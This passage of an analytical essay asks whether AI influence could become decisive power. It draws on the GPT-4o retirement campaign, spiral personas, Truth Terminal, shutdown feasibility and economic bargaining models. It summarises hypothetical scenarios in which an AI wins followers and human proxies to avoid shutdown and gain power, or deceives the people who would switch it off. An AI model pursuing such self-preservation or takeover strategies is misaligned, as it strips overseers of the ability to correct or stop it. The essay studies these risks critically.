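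The owners in Ball's example give up control because keeping it costs too much, whether or not they believe that the machines have a right to decide. Public commitments to human authority would therefore not be enough to stop them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposes common standards so that cautious companies do not lose out to reckless ones. The company writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

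In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi doubts that any of the AI companies has a workable plan. Thezvi argues that most of their leaders know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but that the alternatives they offer are either worse or too unstable to last, with the sole exception of not building superintelligent AI. This view may be too pessimistic about standards that nobody has yet tried to enforce, but it is a fair objection to treating the executives' statements as evidence that people will stay in charge.

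### Appeals to an AI system's own welfare

People might also come to defer to an AI system out of concern for it. If they believed it could suffer, they might think it wrong to delete it or retrain it against its wishes, and then conclude that it should have a say in how people treat it. This reasoning is not absurd, since many groups of people won political rights partly by convincing others that their interests counted. The appeal could succeed even if the system felt nothing, because people would act on their beliefs, and a program trained on human writing can produce a very moving plea.

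A claim to decent treatment does not confer a right to command. A horse, for example, has a claim not to be beaten but no authority over people. Even a right to be heard about one's own treatment would fall far short of authority over how other people are treated. And if AI systems did get votes, someone would have to decide how many to give a system that can run as a million copies.

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball defended human authority on different grounds, arguing that people built society and civilisation and that this history justifies their continued control. He said AI systems may "join that conversation", but that it remains a human one. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no account of virtue or value that would make human control worth defending. Another weakness is that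 established groups have often used their history to keep newcomers out of power. The distinction between a claim to good treatment and a right to rule seems a firmer basis for human authority, because it holds even if AI systems turn out to matter morally.

Suppose a ministry wants to replace the AI system that handles its grants, and officials who have worked with the system for years object that deleting it would be cruel. The ministry could meet their concern by storing a copy and still stop using it for grants. But if the officials won a rule against ever switching the system off or altering it, the overseers would lose their main means of correcting it. The system would be much harder to remove, even though the rule gave it no right to decide anything.

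## Tracing influence into money, followers and office

Officials who refuse to let their ministry delete an AI system protect it, but their loyalty does not give it money, staff or command over anyone. To gain these, its influence has to be turned into other kinds of power. Believers can give money, followers can form an organisation and win office, and people in office can command police and soldiers. In Mann's terms, ideological power becomes economic, political and finally military power.

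### What each conversion loses

Influence has brought money, followers and office. Churches grew rich from bequests, and British trade unions helped to found a party that went on to govern. But people often have one kind of power without the others. The head of a security service may earn a civil servant's salary and have no public following, and a singer with a hundred million fans may endorse a candidate who loses.

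| Conversion | What has to happen | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Belief into donations | People who agree also pay | Most give nothing, and whoever holds the account decides how to spend the rest |
| Followers into an organisation | People accept tasks and trust one another | Many will sign a petition but not do any work, and organisers develop aims of their own |
| Organisation into office | It wins an election or an appointment against rivals | It drops whatever allies and voters will not accept |
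| Office into command of force | Police and soldiers carry out orders | The law forbids some orders, and soldiers may refuse others |

Fewer people take each successive step because each one requires more of them. Participants in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues only had to give up some of a £1 bonus, whereas volunteering can take a weekend and running for office can put a career at risk.

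Control also shrinks, because each step puts another person with their own aims between the original influence and the result. The problem is acute for an AI system, which generally needs a human proxy to hold money or office and use it as the system directs, and who can stop at any time.

Less influence is lost when everyone involved gains. Lyndon Johnson led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s, a post with almost no formal authority. He found out which of the 203 committee seats each senator wanted and arranged exchanges, so senators who disliked him still owed him favours. An AI system that knew what thousands of officials wanted could broker deals on a much larger scale. Each official might prefer the system to have less power, but an official who refused a deal would lose its benefit and barely reduce the system's power.

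Automation could also reduce the losses in the last two steps, because obedient machines would not refuse or stall as Arendt's soldiers or a minister's officials might. That would help whoever controlled the machines, whether a human ruler or an AI system.

### From a million users to fifty people

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users. Of these, 1% become attached to it, 5% of the attached would do something on its behalf, and 10% of those hold a post in which they could affect what happens to it:

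people in useful posts = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50

So 10,000 users are attached, 500 act and 50 of those are well placed. The percentages are invented, and errors in them multiply. Doubling all three would raise the final number to 400, and halving them would lower it to about 6.

Real campaigns can shrink even faster. CallSphere's *QuitGPT Movement Plans In-Person Protest at OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports the movement's claim of 1.5 million participants. The protest against OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense drew around a hundred people, or one for every 15,000 claimed participants, according to the photographer's caption for *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (Hunter, 2026). Most of the others presumably lived far from San Francisco, and a company may worry more about cancelled subscriptions than about a street protest.

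When a decision needs only a few signatures, as many do, it matters more who a chatbot's supporters are than how many it has. Hume's sultan likewise depended on his guards. Fifty people scattered across a country can't win an election, but if three of them decide whether a ministry renews the chatbot's contract, those three could accomplish more than the other 47, or than 10,000 sympathisers with no say in the matter.

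In the hypothetical housing ministry, 200 officials use the AI system all day, and all of them work on grants. Suppose that such heavy use leaves 10% attached to the system and that 20% of those would act on its behalf:

officials who would act = 200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4

Four officials in the right office could matter more than fifty people drawn from a million users. Colleagues, rules and auditors would still limit what they could do, and a minister could move them to another department if they acted too openly.

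### A chatbot's cryptocurrency

Truth Terminal is a well-known case of an AI system's fame turning into money. The researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot from a freely available Llama model and let it post on X. Lazar (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot would answer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot kept promoting a joke religion, which inspired an unknown person to create a cryptocurrency, GOAT, in October 2024. An X user then asked the bot for a wallet address to send it some GOAT.

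When the price of GOAT reached $0.52, the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million tokens, worth $1 million. The price later peaked at $0.85, which valued all the GOAT in existence at almost $900 million. That implies roughly a billion tokens, of which the bot's wallet held about 0.2%. Nearly all of the paper wealth therefore belonged to other people, although a popular post quoted by Daily Dot described the affair as AI systems inventing a meme, spreading it and getting rich.

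On 21 October GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, after a spelling mistake made traders suspect that a human was writing the AI's posts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey replied that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X.

Ayrey held 1.25 million tokens, worth over $800,000 when Lazar wrote, and traders who bought early and sold near the peak would also have profited. An anonymous person created the coin, and traders set its price. The bot could act only through Ayrey, who consulted it about the wallet. It influenced what people bought, but under Lazar's condition about control, Ayrey held the power to spend.

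A later bot might not need a person like Ayrey to make transactions for it. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that software now executes financial transactions with no human involved. That removes one of the losses in turning fame into money, although the bot would still have to find people willing to sell to it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, but users protested and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those first days that used the campaign's hashtag, #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a friend, and 13% described work that depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few hundred people produced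 much of the apparent mass protest.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The petition *Save GPT-4o* called this figure skewed, since ChatGPT had been switching people to other models automatically. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* says that some users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and that others reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Developers are due to lose access to the model on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

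The campaign shrank much as the invented chain does. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October, but 472 on the one asking OpenAI to release the model for research. Just over thirty people had attended a vigil outside the company's offices in February, about one for every 700 signatures on the main petition. Supporters' demands also shrank. They first wanted the model back, then wanted its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) made public, and finally some asked only for a promise not to delete it.

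OpenAI made the decision both times. In August 2025 it restored GPT-4o to the menu for the paying customers who wanted it, at little apparent cost. By February it had made its newer models warmer, partly in response to the first protest, and most users had moved to them. The campaigners had gained six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over its successors, but they could not make the company keep it.

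Messages written by GPT-4o are weak evidence that the model prompted the campaign for its return. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces posts by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, known as roon, who received many private messages asking for GPT-4o's return and found that many were "clearly written by 4o". The senders may have asked the model to draft their complaints. Better evidence would be conversations in which GPT-4o urged people to campaign for it when they had not raised the subject.

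The model could also have gained defenders without seeking them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI did this tuning. It released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year, and in April 2025 it withdrew one that had made the model too flattering. A company can therefore unintentionally create support for its product that later becomes inconvenient for the company.

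However, not all of the campaigners were captivated by a chatbot. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from eight months of the campaign. Besides expressing attachment, people complained that the replacement was inadequate or that the company had treated them unreasonably. Customers make the same complaints about discontinued software to which they have no emotional attachment.

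### Personas that users pass on

Other users have promoted a character that their chatbot played. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) calls these characters "spiral personas", after spirals, one of their favourite subjects. They persuade users to do things that serve certain interests, including getting more such personas to appear. Lopez considered most cases parasitic but many others fairly benign, and found that most did not involve psychosis. Gizmodo reports that she traced the personas to GPT-4o, the only model in which they seemed to arise spontaneously.

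CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the persona and its user began a project in about 30% of cases. Some users set up a forum or published a manifesto, and others tried to move the persona to a different company's model. The figure covers only cases that came to light, and people who publish manifestos are easier to find than people who keep their chats private, so the share among all users who met such a persona could be much lower.

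A persona can spread without planning to, much as a chain letter keeps circulating after its author has forgotten it. *Persona Parasitology* separates a persona's intentions from whatever makes the pattern spread, so a persona that sincerely favours peaceful coexistence could still belong to a pattern that exploits its hosts. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines self-spreading ideas among AI models. The models' replies took up themes from the starting text, such as resonance, echoes and an inevitable great unity.

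Users decided what to publish, and some may have thought of it as art or a game. They gained companionship or a sense of mission, though a few suffered badly. The chatbot companies gained hours of use. People owned the personas' forums and websites and could close them whenever they lost interest, and OpenAI could change or withdraw the model.

### Building a movement first

Nobody has shown that an AI system planned any of this. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post from 2025, considers what might happen if one did. ("Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by imitation, and the cocoon is the human support that would protect the system.) The argument rests on five assumptions:

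- The system understands people and institutions extremely well, but its goals conflict with theirs.
- It can't seize physical infrastructure, or can't do so without a serious risk that people will notice and shut it down.
- Its owners let it communicate with large numbers of people.
- No sudden advance makes seizure safe, so this situation lasts for some time.
- No other AI system is in a position to take a quicker route to power.

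During this period the system can run only in a few large data centres, so it is vulnerable to being switched off. An open attempt to take control of weapons or factories would alarm its owners and several governments, whereas gaining a little more support alarms hardly anyone. The more people value the system, the harder it becomes for a politician or an executive to act against it, and the safer it is for the system to seek more support. The system pursues material power only once this protection is strong enough.

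The post predicts a movement like those behind earlier ideologies, with some true believers, some opportunists and many people who simply benefit. Its argument does not depend on mass hypnosis. It also includes replies to six objections.

| Objection | Reply in the post |
|---|---|
| The argument needs AI progress to slow down at a particular stage | True, but progress could meet such an obstacle |
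| It needs one dominant system | True, but the same obstacle might confine the best systems to the largest data centres |
| Winning people over is as risky as seizing infrastructure | People notice open threats more readily than gradual changes in opinion |
| A world of contented followers sounds pleasant | It would last only until the system no longer needed their consent |
| Alert people would stop the movement early | Those best placed to stop it may profit from it or agree with it |
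| The story is very speculative | Its purpose is to prepare people for the possibility |

The first two replies are concessions. The author also rated how favourable conditions were to the scenario on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave the dominance of a single system only 2. AI systems plan and persuade better now than when the post appeared, which strengthens the argument. But several companies have comparable systems, and a competitor that did not wait might overtake a system that spent years cultivating support.

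The third reply is doubtful even if every assumption holds. Suppose that each small step has only a 1% chance of exposing the plan and that the movement takes 100 steps. If the risks are independent,

chance that nobody finds out = 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

A long series of cautious steps can therefore be riskier than it looks. The argument can still hold if exposure stops mattering once the movement is large, for example because followers dismiss the evidence as an attack by their enemies. Most of the danger would then be in the early steps, when there are few followers to object.

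### Rising through human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reaches a similar conclusion from history. It argues that since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte were able to take over nations, a more capable AI system could pick one or more promising human proxies and help them do the same. The author was responding to a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that people notice new methods of gaining power and push back.

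The post responds to the objection that such rulers were never fully in control. It accepts that others constrained them, but notes that twentieth-century dictators could order whatever military infrastructure they wanted, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. That much control would be enough for an AI system that needed people only until machines could replace them.

A second reply is that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. The author answers that an AI system could wait as well, and that ability reduces the need for luck. Such ruthless ambition is rare in the population but common among dictators, which suggests pursuing power deliberately helps people get it.

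This is sound, but it doesn't make success likely. Suppose a million people enter politics, 100 of them have this kind of ambition, and 10 become dictators, 9 of them from the ambitious 100. Ambition then raises a person's chance from about one in a million to 9%, but 91 of the 100 still fail. Backing several proxies would improve the odds of finding a winner, but it would also add people who might reveal the arrangement.

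As evidence that proxies would be easy to find, the post cites people with "AI psychosis", who have damaged their own lives on behalf of a chatbot persona. These cases show that AI can win devotion, but such people can rarely organise a party or run a ministry. The author recognises this difficulty and suggests that AI might need only one well-placed person, the head of an AI company whose products write code for much of the world and reach almost a billion people. This is the strongest part of the argument, because influencing someone who already holds a powerful position avoids most of the losses involved in turning followers into political office.

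The proxy may still turn out to be disloyal. Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 because he expected to control him, but by the summer of 1934 Papen was out of the cabinet. A proxy who wins office controls police and a treasury, while the AI system that helped still has only its advice to offer. The system's leverage (what it can withhold, or the harm it can impose, if cooperation ends) therefore depends on how much the proxy still needs that advice.

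Readers of the post raised further doubts. One thought AI would surpass humans at persuasion later than at mathematics, because evolution had already made humans very good at persuasion. AI has since beaten champion debaters in text, but leading a movement also takes physical presence, social pressure and years of loyalty. Another reader wondered what a system could do with power if it still needed people to run everything. The answer was that it would have them build robots first, which would give people more time to change their minds.

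### Whether rivals and institutions adapt

The friend's objection that power is contested applies to both arguments. A trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting the price, and a politician who spots a rival's new source of support can copy or attack it. One reader of the second post expected power to spread more evenly because everyone would have persuasive AI.

The response to GPT-4o supports the objection. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. The personas that Lopez described became noticeable around April 2025, and she published her account that September. The cocoon argument uses a reduced score for companies' willingness to tolerate manipulation because OpenAI had limited people's exposure to the model. Attachment to one chatbot also provoked campaigns against chatbots in general. Local News Matters (2026) describes protesters who wanted to hold OpenAI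 to account over its military contract. That dispute was unrelated to attachment, but it shows that people can organise against an AI company as well as on behalf of its product.

However, all of these reactions followed something conspicuous. Spiral personas wrote strange manifestos, and GPT-4o's admirers posted widely on social media about their grief. A system that won support by being useful might give its opponents nothing so obvious to cite. Competition between politicians has not prevented dictatorship either. Germany had rival parties, courts and an active press in 1932, and some of Hitler's rivals helped him into office because they thought they could use him.

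The objection suggests that a takeover through followers or proxies is less likely, but doesn't rule it out. It is weaker where no one has both a reason to resist and the information to do so. A national movement would face rival parties, journalists and other companies' AI systems, but influence over four officials in the housing ministry might face none of them. A town that lost its grant would have reason to complain about the system's influence, but it couldn't do so without knowing that the system had affected the decision.

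## Judging whether influence would be decisive

The best reason to think that influence alone can never be decisive is that somebody else owns the machines an AI system runs on. Decisive influence has to settle major outcomes against opposition. Even if a system had won over four housing officials, or the whole ministry, owners who found its influence intolerable could turn the machines off.

### Whether people could switch it off

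President Trump raised the objection that people "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most AI laboratories already have ways to shut their systems down, but he thinks lawmakers may need to make them compulsory, The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass calls an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. The hypothetical ministry's system fits that description. Its developer could stop the servers, and the ministry could end the contract.

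Axios notes that the most capable systems are harder to stop because they run on many computers at once, so unplugging one machine won't shut them down. Engineers can work on that problem, but they can do less about the people in charge of a shutdown, who have to know of a reason to order it, want to do it, and get others to go along. Hume saw that what a ruler's guards do with their weapons likewise depends on their opinions.

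*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A shutdown could also fail because the developer was unwilling, or because people could not agree in time that the system was out of control. A capable system could cause these failures itself by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

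The study concerns moderately dangerous systems. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, but a system that works through advice and goodwill is unlikely to look like an emergency. Even an open attack can be hard to interpret. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it.

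Suppose that shutting down the ministry's system takes three people: an official who notices the problem, a minister who agrees, and an operator who complies. If each is 95% likely to do their part,

chance of a shutdown = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

If the system's influence lowers each figure to 70%, the chance that all three order a shutdown falls to 34%, even though the system has not tampered with any machine. If any one of the three can order a shutdown alone, the system would have to win over all of them to prevent it. Even at 70% each, the chance that nobody acts is then only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. These figures assume that the three judge independently, which they may not do if they all read the same briefing.

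People may also have good reasons to hesitate before shutting down an AI system. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher, told the news agency AFP that cutting off a system's computing power will become harder as institutions come to rely on it, because doing so will also stop their legitimate work. A minister who knew about the system's slant might still keep it running if it also processed every payment to every town. Her dependence on it would give the system leverage even if it hadn't persuaded her of anything.

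### What people could withhold or destroy

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mathematically how much being needed and being able to do harm would protect people. In the model, humanity and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni uses it to examine when people would end up at least as well off as before AI, even if the AI cared nothing for them.

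| Quantity in the model | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Share people need | The share of resources that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI |
| Sustaining share | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working |
| AI independence | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if people get less than the sustaining share |
| Cost people can impose | What the AI loses if cooperation breaks down, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

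Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People can then get from a quarter of the resources what they used to get from all of them:

share people need = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

Suppose also that the sustaining share is 0.4 and the AI's maximum possible output is 100. If the AI leaves people 0.4 of the resources, it keeps 0.6 and works at full productivity, so it produces 60. If it takes everything, it produces 100 multiplied by its independence.

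| AI independence | Output if it takes everything | Output if it leaves people 0.4 | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 | Leaving people their share |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Leaving people their share |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 | No difference |
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 | Taking everything |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | Taking everything |

Exchange alone can therefore protect people only while independence is below 0.6. The AI's capability doesn't affect this threshold, because making the AI ten times as productive would make every figure in both columns ten times as large. This kind of protection depends on how far the AI can do without people, so a very capable AI that needs them is safer for them than a mediocre one that doesn't.

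Even below 0.6, people may not get a good bargain. With a sustaining share of 0.4, they get more than the 0.25 they need. But if 0.1 were enough to keep them working, an AI in a strong bargaining position could push them towards 0.1, provided a breakdown in the talks would leave them even worse off. People can count only on what they would have if the talks failed, which can be less than they had before AI.

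Above an independence of 0.6, people have to rely on what they can destroy. At 0.8, the AI gets 80 by taking everything and 60 by sharing, so it must stand to lose more than 20 from a breakdown. At full independence the sustaining share no longer matters, and people need only their 0.25. Leaving them that much gives the AI 75 instead of 100, so they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Growth weakens this threat. If people can destroy 40 units when the AI's maximum is 100, they can destroy 0.4 of it, which is enough. Once the maximum reaches 200, the same 40 units are only 0.2 of it.

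Mohseni's model does not include persuasion, but a simple extension shows how persuasion could weaken people's position. The strength of a threat is the damage people could do multiplied by the chance that they would do it. If people could destroy 40% of the AI's output and were 90% likely to act, the AI's expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the AI persuaded enough of them that acting would be wrong, pointless or too expensive, and the chance fell to 50%, the expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. That is below the 0.25 they need, even though they still own the same weapons and switches. In this example, the chance of acting has to stay above 0.25 ÷ 0.4 = 62.5%.

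The objection about the switch also assumes that people act as a single owner. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Influence could therefore help an AI by giving it another source of what it needs. If half the technicians in a country refused to maintain an AI's servers, the AI's admirers among the other half might do the work, so a movement of followers would be useful even if it never won an election.

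The model proves what follows if AI becomes independent of people, but several of its premises, including that one, are assumptions. Independence would require AI that can do all the work humans do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. AI may continue to depend on people if new jobs for them keep appearing. Even a fully independent AI might leave people alone, at no loss to them, because it can get what it wants without their land or energy. Mohseni accepts this possibility but thinks it is less likely if the AI's goals are insatiable.

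Economic growth is less reassuring. If resources became 100 times as productive, people would need only 1% of them, but an independent AI that did not care about people and had nothing to fear from them would have no reason to leave them even that. The American population of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although people could still afford to feed them.

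For a system like the ministry's, the model's results are mostly reassuring about the material side. The system needs people for electricity, repairs and every signature, so its independence is close to zero. If it somehow gained decisive influence, it would still have a strong reason to keep people fed and productive. But the basic model measures only how well off people are, and they could be well off without being in charge. In an extension, Mohseni assumes that people also value being able to correct the AI. Even if the AI's goals are modest, people then do better than before only if it cares about them enough to accept correction.

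### Losing control to nobody in particular

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control even if no AI system planned to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems have never been able to work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen such a system work without people.

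In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and with them much of their say over what the economy produces. States need people to pay taxes and to staff their offices, police forces and armies, and these staff can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Even harmful ideologies have needed living believers, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to disappear. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without living believers.

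Kulveit and colleagues think these systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They would have to protect themselves by voting, without the economic leverage that used to support their vote.

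Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer and have excellent public services but lose any real say in society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Both can start from choices that look sensible at the time. For example, a ministry that expects software to take over reading files may stop training junior officials to read them. Ten years later, it has no senior officials who can work without the software and no quick way to train any.

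By the test of whose wishes the outcome follows, nobody may have decisive influence here. Each company adopts AI to keep up with its competitors, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. People would decisively lose influence without any single actor gaining it. The argument is also only partly about non-material power. It covers advice, culture and the drafting of laws, but also the automation of jobs and armies, which changes who controls physical resources. It better supports the claim that people could lose control without anyone seizing it than the claim that persuasion alone could cause this loss.

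### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, whereas past technologies also provoked reactions that slowed or redirected them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

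Jedlička expects two camps to form. "AI-loyalists" would include employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI, and people who have grown attached to it. Their opponents would be people who had lost work or independence to AI. The result would probably vary between the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and customs differ so much, which counts against the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The expectation of very powerful AI could also provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, to distinguish it from the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development.

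The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it does less to show who would win. The machine-breakers' direct effects were mostly short-lived. Jedlička grants that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that economic pressure would push against any such effort and that automated police could make protest less effective. Their conclusion would hold even if people resisted, as long as the resistance failed.

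An AI system's loyal supporters matter when judging whether its influence would be decisive. A system with no supporters would face united opposition, but the opponents of a system that half the public wanted to keep would first have to fight its supporters.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt the speed of such changes for another reason. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expected the large economic and social effects to take decades and control to remain mainly with people and organisations.

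On this view, institutions are a source of stability, though Kapoor and colleagues think they need serious reform to remain one. They also argue that resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, people will have time to notice a loss of influence and respond.

Delay protects people less well against an AI system's influence than against inventions. A new drug has to pass trials before anyone can take it, but a slanted briefing can influence a minister as soon as they read it. Ministries already carry out what ministers sign, so the system's advice can take effect as quickly as any other ministerial decision. Slow institutional change can also make reliance on AI harder to reverse, since a ministry that takes eight years to reorganise itself around an AI system may need as long to reorganise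 itself without one. Delay offers the most protection against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, and the least against influence over decisions that a few people can make at their desks.

### Signs that influence has become decisive

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme when it severely disempowers most people and becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They focus mainly on people who use AI to rule, but the same standard can apply to an AI system's own influence.

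Influence that nobody has opposed can be strong, but observers can't yet tell whether it is decisive. They can learn more from what happens when people discover the influence, organise against it, or give a rival AI system the chance to replace it.

| Event | Strong influence | Decisive influence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials discover that the system is steering grants | They correct the decisions | They try to correct them, but most still go the system's way |
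| Towns, unions or parliament organise against it | The ministry restricts or replaces the system | The system keeps its role and its effect on grants |
| A rival AI system offers different advice | Officials compare the two and sometimes switch | The original system's preferences still prevail |

By the ministry's standard, the system's influence is decisive if it still determines most of the large grants after officials have tried to stop it. Suppose the system determines the outcome of 24 out of 40 large grants. An auditor then publishes the evidence, and officials try to restore their own priorities. If the system still determines 22 of the next 40, its influence meets the standard. If it determines only 5, its influence was strong while it lasted but not decisive.

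Exposing an AI system's influence tests whether that influence is decisive only if some people object to what is revealed and have the authority to act on it. A useful trial also has to last long enough for them to succeed, because reversing a year of grants may take another year.

Organised opposition is a harder test than exposure because it brings in people who don't depend on the system for their daily work. But opposition can fail for reasons other than the system's influence. If several towns sue the ministry and lose because the developer has better lawyers, the result shows the developer's power. It is better evidence of the system's influence if the judge used the same AI system to summarise the case and the summary made the difference. GPT-4o had a devoted following, but this did not give it decisive influence even over what happened to it.

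Some warning signs can appear before any confrontation. Stead and Hobbs point out that power can become entrenched when a society depends on AI because the alternatives have disappeared. This dependence would be fairly easy to see in the ministry. If officials could once have managed without the system for a month and can now manage for only a day, opposing it has become much harder, whether or not anyone has tried.

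Rival AI systems could limit one another's influence, much as competing experts helped Weber's rulers, but only if they differ enough to disagree. Mohseni points out that copies of one model may act as a single party, and a second product from the same developer may share the first one's slant. In Mohseni's model, competition between AIs for human partners raises the human share of resources only while people have something to offer. With the figures used earlier, competition could give people up to half of all resources when independence is 0.5. Above 0.6 it would not help them, because no AI would gain from a partnership.

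Rivals might instead act as monitors and penalise systems that take too much. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave people 25% of the resources they control, while others leave nothing and use the extra resources to spread. If monitors catch half of the greedy systems and remove 40% of what each one holds,

expected loss = 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

This is less than the 25% that greed saves, so greedy systems spread. If the monitors remove 80%, the expected loss is 40% and greedy systems die out, at least while they are rare. But if the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, they catch fewer offenders as greedy systems become more common among them. The point of no return in this example is

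1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 37.5%

Once more than 37.5% of the systems are greedy, they take over.

Competition among AI systems can also hide a loss of control. The ministry might replace its supplier every year and never come under the lasting influence of any one system. But if every supplier's product summarised the files in much the same way, and officials could no longer read them unaided, the ministry would still be unable to do without AI.

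## Estimating how beliefs about AI power affect conflict

People may follow or fight an AI system because they believe it has power that it lacks. Perceived power is what others believe an actor could do, whether or not they are right. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a reputation for power is itself power, because it attracts people who need protection (*Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Standard Ebooks). He wrote that success also brings power, because it gives a man a reputation for wisdom or good luck, which makes others fear him or rely on him.

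Hobbes also counted eloquence as power, because people mistake it for good judgement. He thought the sciences brought very little power, because few people can recognise scientific knowledge unless they have some themselves. AI systems write fluently on almost any subject, and a machine that proves a famous theorem can impress people who cannot follow the proof. Suppose the AI system in the hypothetical housing ministry correctly predicts three budget cuts in a row, perhaps by luck. Officials start asking for its opinion more often, and towns write their grant applications to suit what it tends to favour. The system now has more influence over grants, although it is no better at its job.

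A reputation for power can also make enemies. Some Americans who tell pollsters they fear AI may want to restrict it before it can do what they fear, and governments have gone to war for similar reasons.

### Russia before 1914

Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, examined how strong European governments thought Russia was before the First World War. Political scientists had often measured strength with statistics, and one such measure gave Russia 18% of world power. Wohlforth recalculated it with Russia's share reduced to 10% and the difference given to Germany, which was closer to how people saw the two countries at the time. Another statistical study had found the great powers in balance in 1905 and out of balance by 1910, but contemporaries thought the balance was at its worst in 1905, the year Russia lost a war to Japan, and had only begun to recover by 1910.

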